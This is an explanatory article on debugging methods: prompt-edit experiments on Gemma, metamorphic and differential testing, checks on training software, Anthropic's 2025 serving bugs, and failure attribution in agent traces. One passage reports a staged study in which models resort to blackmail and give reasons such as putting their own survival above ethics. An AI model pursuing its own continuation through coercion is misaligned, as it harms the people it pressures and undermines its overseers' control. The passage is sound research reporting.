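| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The names clearly affect the error. Replacing them with `a` and `b` almost eliminates it, while using `upper` and `lower`, which also suggest limits, brings much of it back. The error persists without the surrounding script, so the script doesn't seem to matter.

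Editing one name at a time shows that the high error rate requires both `min` and `max`, just as the failure in the eight-line input requires both lines 3 and 6. With `min` but not `max`, the error occurs only 17% of the time. An investigator who had renamed only `min` would have seen the error nearly disappear and might have blamed `min` alone.

The last row is harder to interpret. The investigator was testing whether Gemma avoids pointing out bugs in order to seem helpful. Asking for bugs in the prompt lowered the error rate by 44 points, but the investigator called the idea refuted because the error persisted. The request may simply have led Gemma to check the code more carefully.

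An investigation like this costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator and judge: $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the edits and $0.75 for the judge's five readings. A lighter version, with five to eight edits, 10 responses per edit and one reading, costs about $0.90. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study, which Karvonen and colleagues ran on their own servers. Someone investigating a commercial model would also need to buy up to 450 responses for the edits alone.

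### How edits can mislead

It is hard to change only one thing in a piece of text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Most of the apparent gender bias could therefore come from the model's sensitivity to any rewording.

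Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. This comparison can still detect real effects. They found a clear gender bias when they used it on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies. The fall in the `randomNum` error from 87% to 3% is also far larger than the effect of rewording in the medical questions, and several other edits to the same prompt had little effect.

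A language model asked to write the edits may change the grammar or tone along with the intended feature. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to cancel out much of this. To study the effect of sentiment, for example, an investigator has a model rewrite a positive text as negative and then rewrite the result as positive. The investigator compares the two rewrites and ignores the original, so that both texts carry the side effects of rewriting.

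Some behaviour changes with almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose heroine is named Sarah under one wording of the prompt and Anna under a slightly different one. An investigator can find an edit that changes the name, but a second edit with the same purpose may not change it. When Karvonen and colleagues had an agent recreate their edits from descriptions of each edit's purpose, about 90% of the results held up. They had already removed between a third and two-thirds of the cases, mainly because the proposed cause was too vague. The 90% therefore applies to behaviours with fairly clear causes and is weak evidence about odd behaviour in general.

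Thirty responses per edit are usually too few to detect rare behaviour. A fault that affects 1% of responses has a 74% chance of not appearing in a batch of 30, and CHIVE would discard it even if it did appear. By the formula used earlier for comparing pass rates, distinguishing a 1% rate from zero takes roughly 780 responses per edit. Looking first for a version of the input that fails more often, as Valle and colleagues' shortened inputs did, may take fewer responses.

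Alternative causes are a problem for both shrinking and editing. Suppose line 3 and line 6 can each cause the failure alone. ddmin keeps the first half, narrows it to line 3 and stops without identifying line 6. An engineer who fixes line 3 will then see the same failure. Deleting one line at a time from the full input misses both triggers, just as ablation misses two prompt instructions that have the same harmful effect. The engineer has to fix the first trigger and search again, or remove suspected triggers in combination.

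An edit can also fail because it doesn't fit its surroundings. Researchers sometimes edit a model's written reasoning to learn which steps matter. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied a staged scenario in which models often resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences inserted in the middle of the reasoning to discourage the blackmail had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point worked much better, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A researcher who had tried only the handwritten sentences could have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

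Macar and colleagues also tested whether the models' stated motives drove their choices. Some responses included reasoning such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences and regenerated the rest of the response many times, removing the idea again whenever it came back. The choice between blackmail and other actions barely changed, which suggests that the sentences about survival weren't driving it. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore suggest an edit to try, but it can't replace testing that edit.

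Finally, the search may never include the right edit. ddmin only deletes, so it can't show that a failure is caused by something missing from the input. CHIVE tests only the explanations its investigator thinks of. Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model to propose an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses in nearly every case, but 10 to 15 edits cover only the low end of that range. Some causes aren't in the text. For example, rewording a fresh request would never have revealed Claude Code's idle-session bug.

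### What a successful edit proves

In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller confirmed the cause of the sorting failure by running the program with and without that cause. A successful prompt edit supports the same kind of conclusion, but by comparing how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit. Renaming `max` and `min` shows that those names affected how often Gemma-3-27B misstated the range with that prompt and those sampling settings.

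Finding out whether the names matter in other prompts takes more experiments, which CHIVE sometimes runs. When a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave, the investigator tried other prompts. The model also produced the sine wave in response to other MATLAB requests, but never for R or JavaScript, which supports a broader claim about how it writes MATLAB.

The `randomNum` edits also don't show what happens inside Gemma between reading the names and stating the range. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit with a different kind of edit in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They asked models who was at fault in personal disputes, and added a suggestion that the story's author was at fault. The accuracy of one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 72.3% to 62.5%, though only 113 of 500 responses mentioned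 the suggestion. This showed that the suggestion had an effect, but to find out where in the network it acted, they had to copy activations from one run into another.

The edits also don't explain how Gemma came to make the mistake. One plausible guess is that most functions in its training text with parameters called `max` and `min` return values between the two. Testing that would require training a model on different text.

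## Checking behaviour when the right answer is unknown

Shrinking an input and editing a prompt both depend on a test that detects the fault. CHIVE's investigator could tell that Gemma's range of 2 to 9 was wrong because the arithmetic is easy to redo. With many systems, nobody knows the right answer. For example, an engineer who asks a program for next week's weather or the cheapest route round 500 shops usually can't say what the output should be. Software testers call a means of judging outputs an oracle, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem.

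Without an oracle, engineers can still compare a program's outputs for related inputs, or compare the outputs of two programs that should compute the same thing. They can also check invariants, conditions that should hold on every correct run.

### Metamorphic relations

T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed comparing a program's outputs with each other in 1998, and according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), Meta, NASA and Google have since used the method. It relies on metamorphic relations, which are rules linking the outputs for related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define one as an implication:

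Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the program under test, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs. If the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs don't satisfy Rₒ, at least one output is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

Suppose a program f should square its input. Then f(−x) must equal f(x), and an engineer can check this for a 40-digit number without knowing its square. A program that mishandles minus signs will fail this check, but one that only removes the sign will pass, because 7 and −7 both give 7. A second check, that doubling the input quadruples the output, catches that program, since 14 gives 14 instead of 28. However, a program that returns three times the square passes both checks.

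In Cho and colleagues' language-model example, an older version of GPT-4 had to judge whether a description of a man playing implied that he was performing. Paraphrasing the text shouldn't change the answer, but GPT-4 answered "neutral" for one version and "entailment" for the other. "Neutral" was correct, because the man could have been playing at home, but the test found the fault just by comparing the two answers.

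Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. They ran 561,267 tests, and the models violated the relation in 99,099 (18%). The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% doesn't apply directly to all 99,099 violations.

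False alarms came most often from rewrites that changed the input too much or too little. One deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", so there was little reason to expect the same answer. Other false alarms came from the software that compared the answers. It treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of one King Charles's relation to the other, although both are true.

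Repeating a test doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran each test that had reported a violation nine more times. Among the hand-checked cases, 46% of the false alarms due to bad rewrites recurred in all ten runs, but only 21% of the real faults did. A bad rewrite stays the same in every run, whereas a model's mistake may depend on random sampling.

The relations also missed many errors. In about 37% of the tests, the model's answer to the original input disagreed with a human label, and in nearly three-quarters of those the relation still held. A model that misreads one wording often misreads the paraphrase in the same way. All three models are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. A current model would probably also write better paraphrases than Hermes 2, which did the harder rewrites.

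The relation that a test checks can also be false. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used language models to adapt checks from old bug reports to similar functions in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. One report concerned multiplication, where swapping the two numbers mustn't change the result. A language model applied the same rule to `fmod`, which computes the remainder of a division. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves 1, but dividing 3 by 7 leaves 3, so correct code breaks the rule. A later step in their method caught this mistake.

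Some false relations are harder to recognise. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that added spaces to the end of a file in YAML, a format for settings. The spaces are usually harmless but change the meaning of certain blocks of text, so the test raised false alarms. ChatGPT's correction removed only those that resembled the examples it had received.

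The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between weak relations, which miss failures, and strong ones, which raise false alarms. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies an exception in optimisation, the search for the cheapest or best plan, where engineers can prove relations mathematically. For example, if every cost in a delivery problem doubles, the lowest possible total must double too, whatever the best route is.

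### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two implementations of the same function on the same input and compares the results. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

It is hard to define when two neural network programs disagree, because rounding can make correct programs give different results if they add the same numbers in a different order. Much AI hardware uses bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Just above 256, bf16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

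Bugs in the software that trains language models often cause no visible failure. The loss, which measures the model's error on its training examples, may keep falling while the program produces the wrong weights. To catch these bugs, an engineer needs a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding and narrow enough to expose them. *TTrace* (2025) sets one by calculating how large rounding errors can become during training. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's system for checking training software, measures the noise instead.

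One of Plumbline's checks runs a single training step in two independent implementations. It compares their gradients, the numbers that determine how training changes each weight:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Plumbline compares two implementations by computing s, the size of the difference between their gradients divided by the size of the reference gradient. To measure noise, it also computes s between two identical runs, and between 16-bit and 32-bit runs of the reference. It reports a failure if s between the implementations is more than four times the larger of these two noise levels.

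In runs without known defects, s reached 3.44 times the noise, which is fairly close to the limit. Steps that had a known defect and failed the check scored at least 4.35. The 4.35 figure is weak evidence that the check catches most defects, because it leaves out any defective steps that passed. In other checks where a tolerance could hide a fault, Plumbline inserts that fault into a copy of the data and requires the check to catch it.

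In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the loss kept falling. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32.

In one case, the software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some weight matrices swapped. The matrices were square, so checking their dimensions didn't reveal the error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell as usual. In another case, the program stored its weights in bf16 and added very small updates to them. Rounding erased the updates, just as bf16 rounds 256 + 1 back to 256, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same.

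Comparing intermediate results can also help locate a fault. An engineer can see that an activation differs between two programs without knowing what it means. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies silent errors in the software that runs trained language models for users. Its system matches the steps of a faulty program with those of a reference program and looks for the cause of the difference. On a benchmark of real errors, it diagnosed 80% correctly at the first attempt and 88% within five. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the software's developers confirmed.

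Comparing two implementations doesn't reveal a bug that they share. Zhang and colleagues found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, 23 of which had existed for more than three years. Comparing CPU results with GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31. For instance, a function that should report whether certain hardware supports the bf16 number format gave the wrong answer whichever processor ran the test.

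An independent reference is therefore more useful than a second run of the same code. Plumbline's step check usually takes its reference from the model's official release and runs it on a CPU, but Wen and colleagues note that if the framework under test uses the same code, the check can't detect bugs in that code. For one of their models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no suitable reference existed, and the check gave no verdict.

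### Learning invariants from past runs

Someone has to think of a metamorphic relation or write a second implementation, but a program can find rules to check by searching records of past runs for ones that always held. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced in 1999, does this for ordinary software.

Daikon records the values of a program's variables each time the program enters or leaves a function. It fills in templates such as "x is constant", "x ≤ y" and "this list is in order" with every suitable variable, and discards each resulting rule as soon as a recorded run breaks it. If the first few users of a sorting program type only positive numbers, Daikon keeps the rule "the first number is positive" until someone enters a list that starts with −3, but it keeps "the output is in order" as long as the program sorts correctly.

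Some rules fit the recorded values only by coincidence. Suppose a variable ranges over 100 whole numbers including zero, and zero hasn't appeared in n recorded values. If all 100 were equally likely, the probability of this would be (1 − 1/100)ⁿ. After 50 values that is about 61%, so zero's absence would be very weak evidence for the rule "x is never zero". After 500 values it is about 0.7%. Daikon reports a rule only if the probability of coincidence, calculated in this way, is low enough.

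The calculation can't detect a bug that was present in every recorded run. In Zeller's `sample` program, the faulty line always passed `argc` to the sorting function as `size`. A tool that recorded both values would infer that `size` must equal `argc` and then report Zeller's correction as a violation.

### TrainCheck

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training neural networks. Its example is BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. The model is too big for one GPU, so the software splits the large layers between several and gives each GPU a full copy of certain small layers. These copies must stay identical.

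A bug in the DeepSpeed library limited the size of gradients in the small layers only on the first GPU. The copies of these layers on different GPUs slowly drifted apart, but the loss looked normal. The developers noticed after 10 days, and only because they were investigating another error. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, say that engineers still rely on coarse, noisy signals like the loss, which they sample only periodically.

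Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, records function calls and changes to the model during training runs that worked properly. It then fills in templates such as "these two values are equal", "this event happens during that one" and "these calls happen in this order" to form rules. Unlike Daikon, it doesn't discard a rule after one counterexample. For example, the rule "weights on different GPUs are equal" fails for every layer the software splits, and in one set of records it held once for every 38 times it failed.

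TrainCheck instead sorts the recorded cases into those where the rule held and those where it failed, and looks for a condition that separates them. For BLOOM's rule, the condition is a flag marking the weights as not split. Both copies were also on GPUs when the rule held, but this was also true when it failed, so TrainCheck drops the GPU condition. If no condition separates the two groups, TrainCheck discards the rule as a coincidence.

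Jiang and colleagues learned their rules from official example programs, using at most four GPUs and 100 training steps. They reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18, each within one step of when the fault first took effect. In the BLOOM reproduction, for example, the faulty limit first took effect at step 2, and TrainCheck reported it at step 3. The reports identified the exact cause in ten of the 18 cases and came close in the other eight. Tools that monitor loss or accuracy for odd changes caught only two of the 20 errors.

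TrainCheck missed one error that miscounted the total number of training steps and another that lost weights when saving the model. It doesn't track the ordinary variables involved. It usually slowed programs by less than 2%, although very small test programs took up to 1.6 times as long.

| Example programs used to learn the rules | False positive rate on other working programs |
|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | below 2% |
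| 2 or 3 | below 5% |

Even a low false-alarm rate can leave many alarms to read, because six example programs produced about 3,000 rules. When Jiang and colleagues applied rules from a small graph network to a user's language model that was failing to learn, they got 100 violations. About half were real, and together these pointed to the cause, which was that the optimiser (the part of the program that updates the weights) held the wrong set of weights. Most of the rest came from rules that reflected features of the original example, including 26 violations for not calling a function that the language model had no reason to call.

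Many true rules are also useless because they describe stable functions that nobody is likely to break. Jiang and colleagues cut the 3,000 rules to 100 by favouring important functions that had received less testing or were more likely to change. Coverage also depends on the examples chosen. Only one of the 15 DeepSpeed tutorials used a design called mixture of experts, so a random selection of tutorials would often provide no rule for catching a bug in that feature.

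TrainCheck could catch the BLOOM bug because its example program used a different, working optimiser. If it had learned from runs with the faulty optimiser, the copies would have differed in those runs too, and it would probably have inferred that they didn't need to match.

### Prophecy: rules about unnamed neurons

TrainCheck's rules concern functions and variables that programmers have named. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, infer rules about the activations inside a finished network. A neuron here is a unit that produces one of these numbers. Each rule has the form:

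σ(F_l(x)) ⇒ P(F(x))

F_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l for input x. If these activations fit the pattern σ, the network's output F(x) should have the property P, such as being the digit 2.

Prophecy runs the network on many inputs and records the activations and outputs. It then trains a decision tree to predict a property of the output from the activations. The tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as "is neuron 12 above zero?", and a path that leads to only one outcome becomes a rule. Gopinath and colleagues check the rules on new inputs and can also give them to a solver, a program that searches for a mathematical proof or a counterexample.

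The method was tried on a small network that reads handwritten digits. One rule for the digit 2 specifies which of 15 neurons must be on or off. It covered 917 training images without an error and was right for 94.66% of the test images it applied to. The solver proved that the rule excludes six of the other nine digits within the range of values covered by those training images. It timed out on the remaining three.

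A rule for the digit 5 did better. It made no test errors, and the solver proved it in 15 seconds. But this rule concerns the network's last layer, which has ten neurons, evidently one for each digit. The rule is that the neuron for 5 is high and most of the others are low, which comes close to restating the output.

Results for CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, show how easily a rule can fit the training data by coincidence. Gopinath and colleagues recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 pictures of cars and trucks, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP will label a picture correctly. Two rules with perfect training scores were right for only 36% and 67% of the test images they applied to.

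The published percentages match a test set of 100 pictures that CLIP labelled correctly and 49 that it didn't. Predicting "correct" for every picture would be right 67% of the time, so the second rule adds nothing. Gopinath and colleagues' own figures suggest that the rules are coincidental, although the team considers them promising. There are over 500 times as many activations as pictures, so some combination will almost certainly separate the training examples by luck.

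Even a sound rule of this kind doesn't reveal what any neuron represents. An engineer can use it to flag unusual inputs, but a violation only gives the positions and values of some neurons.

### The Claude serving bugs of August and September 2025

About six months before the Claude Code trouble, three other faults reduced the quality of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the software that runs the models for users.

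| Fault | Began | Fix | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | From September 4 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for million-token contexts |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Unsuitable tokens received high probabilities |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 (the account gives both) | From September 4 | The software could drop the most probable token |

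At first, the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, too few to change an average test score much. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The system also tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people got many bad replies while others noticed nothing.

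The second fault inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Claude also runs on Nvidia and Amazon chips, so the fault could affect some users of a model and not others.

The compiler fault was the hardest to find. Claude's software uses top-p sampling, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and picks among those at random. A large model is spread over many chips, so finding the most probable tokens requires coordination between them.

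In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. The error occurred because the model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, the native format of the TPU's vector unit, to make them faster. As a result, operations that should have picked the same token as most probable sometimes picked different ones.

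In a simplified example, the highest token probability is 0.501, which rounds to 0.5 in bf16. If one operation finds the maximum in 32-bit numbers and another keeps every token whose bf16 probability is at least that maximum, the most likely token fails the comparison and is dropped.

In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch. They removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate version of top-k, which finds the k highest values in a list. The approximation should only have risked mistakes among the least probable tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

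The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The bug's symptoms depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools, probably because the compiler optimises neighbouring operations together, so adding a debugging tool also changes the machine code.

The engineers eventually wrote a small reproducer, which gave correct results on a CPU, and sent it to the compiler team. This differential test suggested that the fault lay in how the operation ran on TPUs, not in the logic of the code. Testing such code only on a CPU would therefore not have revealed the fault.

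Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company switched to exact top-k, which was no longer prohibitively slow, and moved some other operations to 32-bit numbers.

Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and it has since developed more sensitive ones.

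### A rule that would have caught the compiler fault

By definition, top-p sampling starts with the most probable token, so it must keep that token for every prompt and threshold. This invariant also holds for approximate top-k working as intended, which should risk dropping only the least probable tokens. Checking it doesn't require judging whether Claude's answer is good, and one clear violation is enough to show a fault.

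To apply it, a program could record all the token probabilities and which tokens survived, then compare the highest probability overall with the highest among the survivors. The comparison should use a single number format and allow for ties, so that ordinary rounding doesn't cause false alarms.

Recording the whole list might change the compiled program and make the bug disappear, as debugging tools did. A lighter check would use only the chosen token and the highest probability. If the threshold is 0.99 and one token has a probability of 0.995, that token reaches the threshold alone, so the software must choose it, and any other choice reveals a fault. This check catches fewer faults because it applies only when the model is nearly certain.

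Either check would have to run on live traffic or reproduce the affected batch sizes and configurations, because a test with one short prompt at a time could miss the bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had seen the most probable token disappear. A permanent check for that symptom would have kept working after they removed the workaround, whatever they believed about the cause.

The same invariant would have missed the other two faults. In the corrupted output, the unsuitable tokens had received high probabilities, so the software could select tokens correctly and still produce bad text. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters, the symptom of this fault. The misrouted requests broke a different rule, which was that short requests should go to short-context servers. To check that rule, an engineer needs a record of each request's length and the server that handled it.

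## Reconstructing the order of events from messages and logs

Many faults are hard to trace because one request passes through several components, each of which may call others. When an online shop's page loads slowly, the delay could be in the web server, the login service or the database. Engineers who can't look inside any of these can still find the delay by working out which messages between them caused which others.

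### Inferring causes from timing

In *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes*, Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues (2003) presented two algorithms that reconstruct the order of events from little more than the time, sender and receiver of each message. Neither algorithm requires changes to the components.

Their nesting algorithm is for systems in which every call gets a reply. Suppose A calls B, and B has to call C before it can answer:

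| Time (ms) | Message |
|---|---|
| 0 | A calls B |
| 10 | B calls C |
| 40 | C replies to B |
| 50 | B replies to A |

The algorithm first pairs each call with its reply. A calls B at 0 ms and gets a reply at 50 ms. B calls C at 10 ms and gets a reply at 40 ms. Because the second exchange falls within the first, A's call may have caused B's call. If so, B worked for 10 ms before calling C, C took 30 ms, and B needed another 10 ms to finish.

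Now suppose A also calls B at 4 ms and B also calls C at 14 ms, with replies at 44 and 54 ms. Both of B's calls fit inside both of A's calls, so there are two possible causes for each. The table shows the delay between cause and effect in each case:

| | If A's call at 0 ms caused it | If A's call at 4 ms caused it |
|---|---|---|
| B's call to C at 10 ms | 10 ms | 6 ms |
| B's call to C at 14 ms | 14 ms | 10 ms |

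The algorithm scores each delay by how often it occurs in the whole recording. A call with two possible causes adds half a point to each of the two delays. A delay of 10 ms gets half a point from each of B's calls, for a total of one point, while delays of 6 ms and 14 ms get half a point each. The algorithm therefore matches B's call at 10 ms with A's call at 0 ms, and B's call at 14 ms with A's call at 4 ms.

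With only two requests, this is not much better than a guess, since B might have handled the second request faster and overtaken the first. A longer recording provides better evidence. If B handles another 100 requests one at a time and calls C after 10 ms each time, the score for 10 ms rises to 101 points, while the other two delays stay at half a point each.

The algorithm also lowers the score of a possible cause if it has already matched that cause with another call running at the same time. This usually helps separate simultaneous requests, but it causes mistakes when B calls C twice at once.

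Aguilera and colleagues wrote the convolution algorithm for systems that don't send replies, such as mail servers, which just pass messages on. It compares the timing of whole streams of messages. Suppose B receives messages from A at 0, 37 and 90 ms, and sends messages to C at 10, 47 and 100 ms. Adding 10 ms to the times B received messages makes all three match the times it sent them, while any other shift matches at most one.

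To find such shifts in a long recording, the algorithm divides time into short slots and computes a correlation for every possible shift d:

R(d) = Σₜ s₁(t) × s₂(t + d)

Here s₁(t) is the square root of the number of messages that B received from A in slot t, and s₂(t) is the same for the messages B sent. A sharp peak in R at 10 ms suggests that B often sends a message 10 ms after receiving one. The algorithm might require a peak to be four standard deviations above the average. It then follows the matching messages to the next component and repeats the process there.

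The convolution algorithm can't find rare events, because a few messages don't produce a peak. It is also slow. It took almost two hours on a recording of about 200,000 messages, while the nesting algorithm took 2.3 seconds on the same recording with a faster computer.

### How accurate the two algorithms were

Aguilera and colleagues wanted to test the algorithms on a busy commercial service but couldn't get access to one, so they used simulated traffic, a sample online shop called PetStore, and the headers of 11,683 emails that one of them had received. Email headers list the servers each message passed through. The researchers knew the true paths in these cases, so they could hide the paths from the algorithms and then check the results against them.

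| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated web service | Add 200 ms of delay to one web server | The nesting algorithm found about 184 ms of extra delay there, and the convolution algorithm about 200 ms |
| PetStore | Add 50 ms to one page component | The nesting algorithm's estimate for that component rose from 3 ms to 68 ms |
| Email | Recover the routes between servers with the convolution algorithm | 21% to 29% false positives, but no frequent route missed |

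Almost all the false email routes were rare. When Aguilera and colleagues ignored routes with fewer than 100 messages, no false ones remained except at the coarsest time setting. The nesting algorithm also ranked the most common paths in the simulated service nearly correctly, and most of its errors involved paths that were almost tied.

Losing up to about 1% of the messages made no difference to the nesting algorithm, and losing up to 10% did only moderate harm. It generally found more false paths when more requests overlapped or when delays varied more.

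Aguilera and colleagues meant the algorithms for finding slow components, not for diagnosing incorrect behaviour. If a database quickly returns the wrong price, the timing of its messages looks normal.

### Passing an identifier along with each request

Engineers can avoid most of this guesswork by labelling requests. The first component to receive a request gives it a random identifier, and every component copies that identifier into the messages it sends while working on the request. Aguilera and colleagues mention two early systems that did this, Magpie and Pinpoint. X-Trace (2007) and Google's Dapper (described in 2010) developed the idea further. OpenTelemetry is now a widely used open standard for it.

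In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of one piece of work. Each span contains its own identifier, the identifier of the whole request, and the identifier of the span that called it, so software can link the spans into a tree. In the earlier example, B's call to C at 14 ms would carry the identifier of its request, so nobody would have to infer the request from typical delays. The method also works for a request that happens only once.

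The main drawback is that every component has to pass on the request's identifier. Engineers must add tracing code to each one or use a library that does it for them. If a supplier's closed component drops the identifier, any calls it makes will look like new, unrelated requests.

Storing every trace is also expensive, so busy services often keep only a sample. Suppose a team records one request in 1,000, and a fault affects one in 10,000. A million requests will include about 100 faulty ones, but the team has about a 10% chance of recording any of them. Some systems wait until each request has finished and keep those that were slow or ended in an error. This catches crashes and timeouts, but misses wrong answers that arrive on time.

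Identifiers also don't show what happens inside a component. A span may show that B spent 10 ms on a request before calling C, but not whether B was calculating something or waiting for another request to release a file. If it was waiting, the cause of the delay is in a different trace.

### Why order isn't enough to establish cause

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave the standard definition of order between components in 1978. One event happened before another in any of these cases:

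- Both took place in the same process, one after the other.
- The first was the sending of a message and the second was its arrival.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

If neither event happened before the other in this sense, they are concurrent, whatever the clocks show. This definition is useful because clocks on different machines can disagree. If C's clock is 20 ms behind, C may appear to receive a call before B sends it, even though B must have sent it first.

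A cause has to happen before its effect, so engineers can use the order of events to rule out some explanations, but not to choose between the rest. If B is a single process, the arrivals of both of A's calls happened before B called C at 14 ms, but perhaps only one of them led to that call.

The same is true of regular delays. If a timer makes A and B each send a message every minute, B's message may always follow A's by 10 ms even though the timer, a confounder, caused both. Even an identifier shows only which request B was serving when it called C. B might have made the same call whatever the request contained, and only an intervention can show whether it would have.

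### Finding the decisive step in an agent's work

The order of an AI agent's steps is usually known, because the software that runs the agent logs them in sequence. This log, called a trace, contains the prompts, the tool calls and their results, and often the reasoning the model wrote before acting. When the task fails, the hard part is finding which of perhaps hundreds of steps was responsible, which researchers call failure attribution. If several agents worked together, it includes finding the responsible agent.

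*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a group of agents looked for the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly found Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Quincy therefore appears in more than one step, although only the step where the agent misread the result introduced it.

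Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step by imagining a correction. Let τ be a failed run, and let τ′ be the same run with one step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. Let Z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The step is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest.

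Other definitions give different answers. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the invention, because it was the first error whose correction would have saved the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) would blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several expert views of the same failure instead of a single correct answer.

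Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels at first. GPT-4o was best at finding the agent when it read the whole trace at once, and was right 53.5% of the time. It was best at finding the step when it read one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing.

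Chen and colleagues argue that part of the problem was missing information, because the Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, includes both. A language model agent that could search these full traces found the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to about 17%. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are no longer the strongest, so newer models may do better.

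Guo and colleagues instead check whether an agent faithfully uses information from an earlier step each time it draws on one. Knowing only which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four datasets where they tested this.

### Why the highest scores are misleading

The most impressive result of 2026 is from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose method found the exact step containing the error in 90.9% of the text traces in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. Who&When Pro's creators took successful runs, inserted an error at one step, and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the labels very reliable, but may also make the errors easy to recognise.

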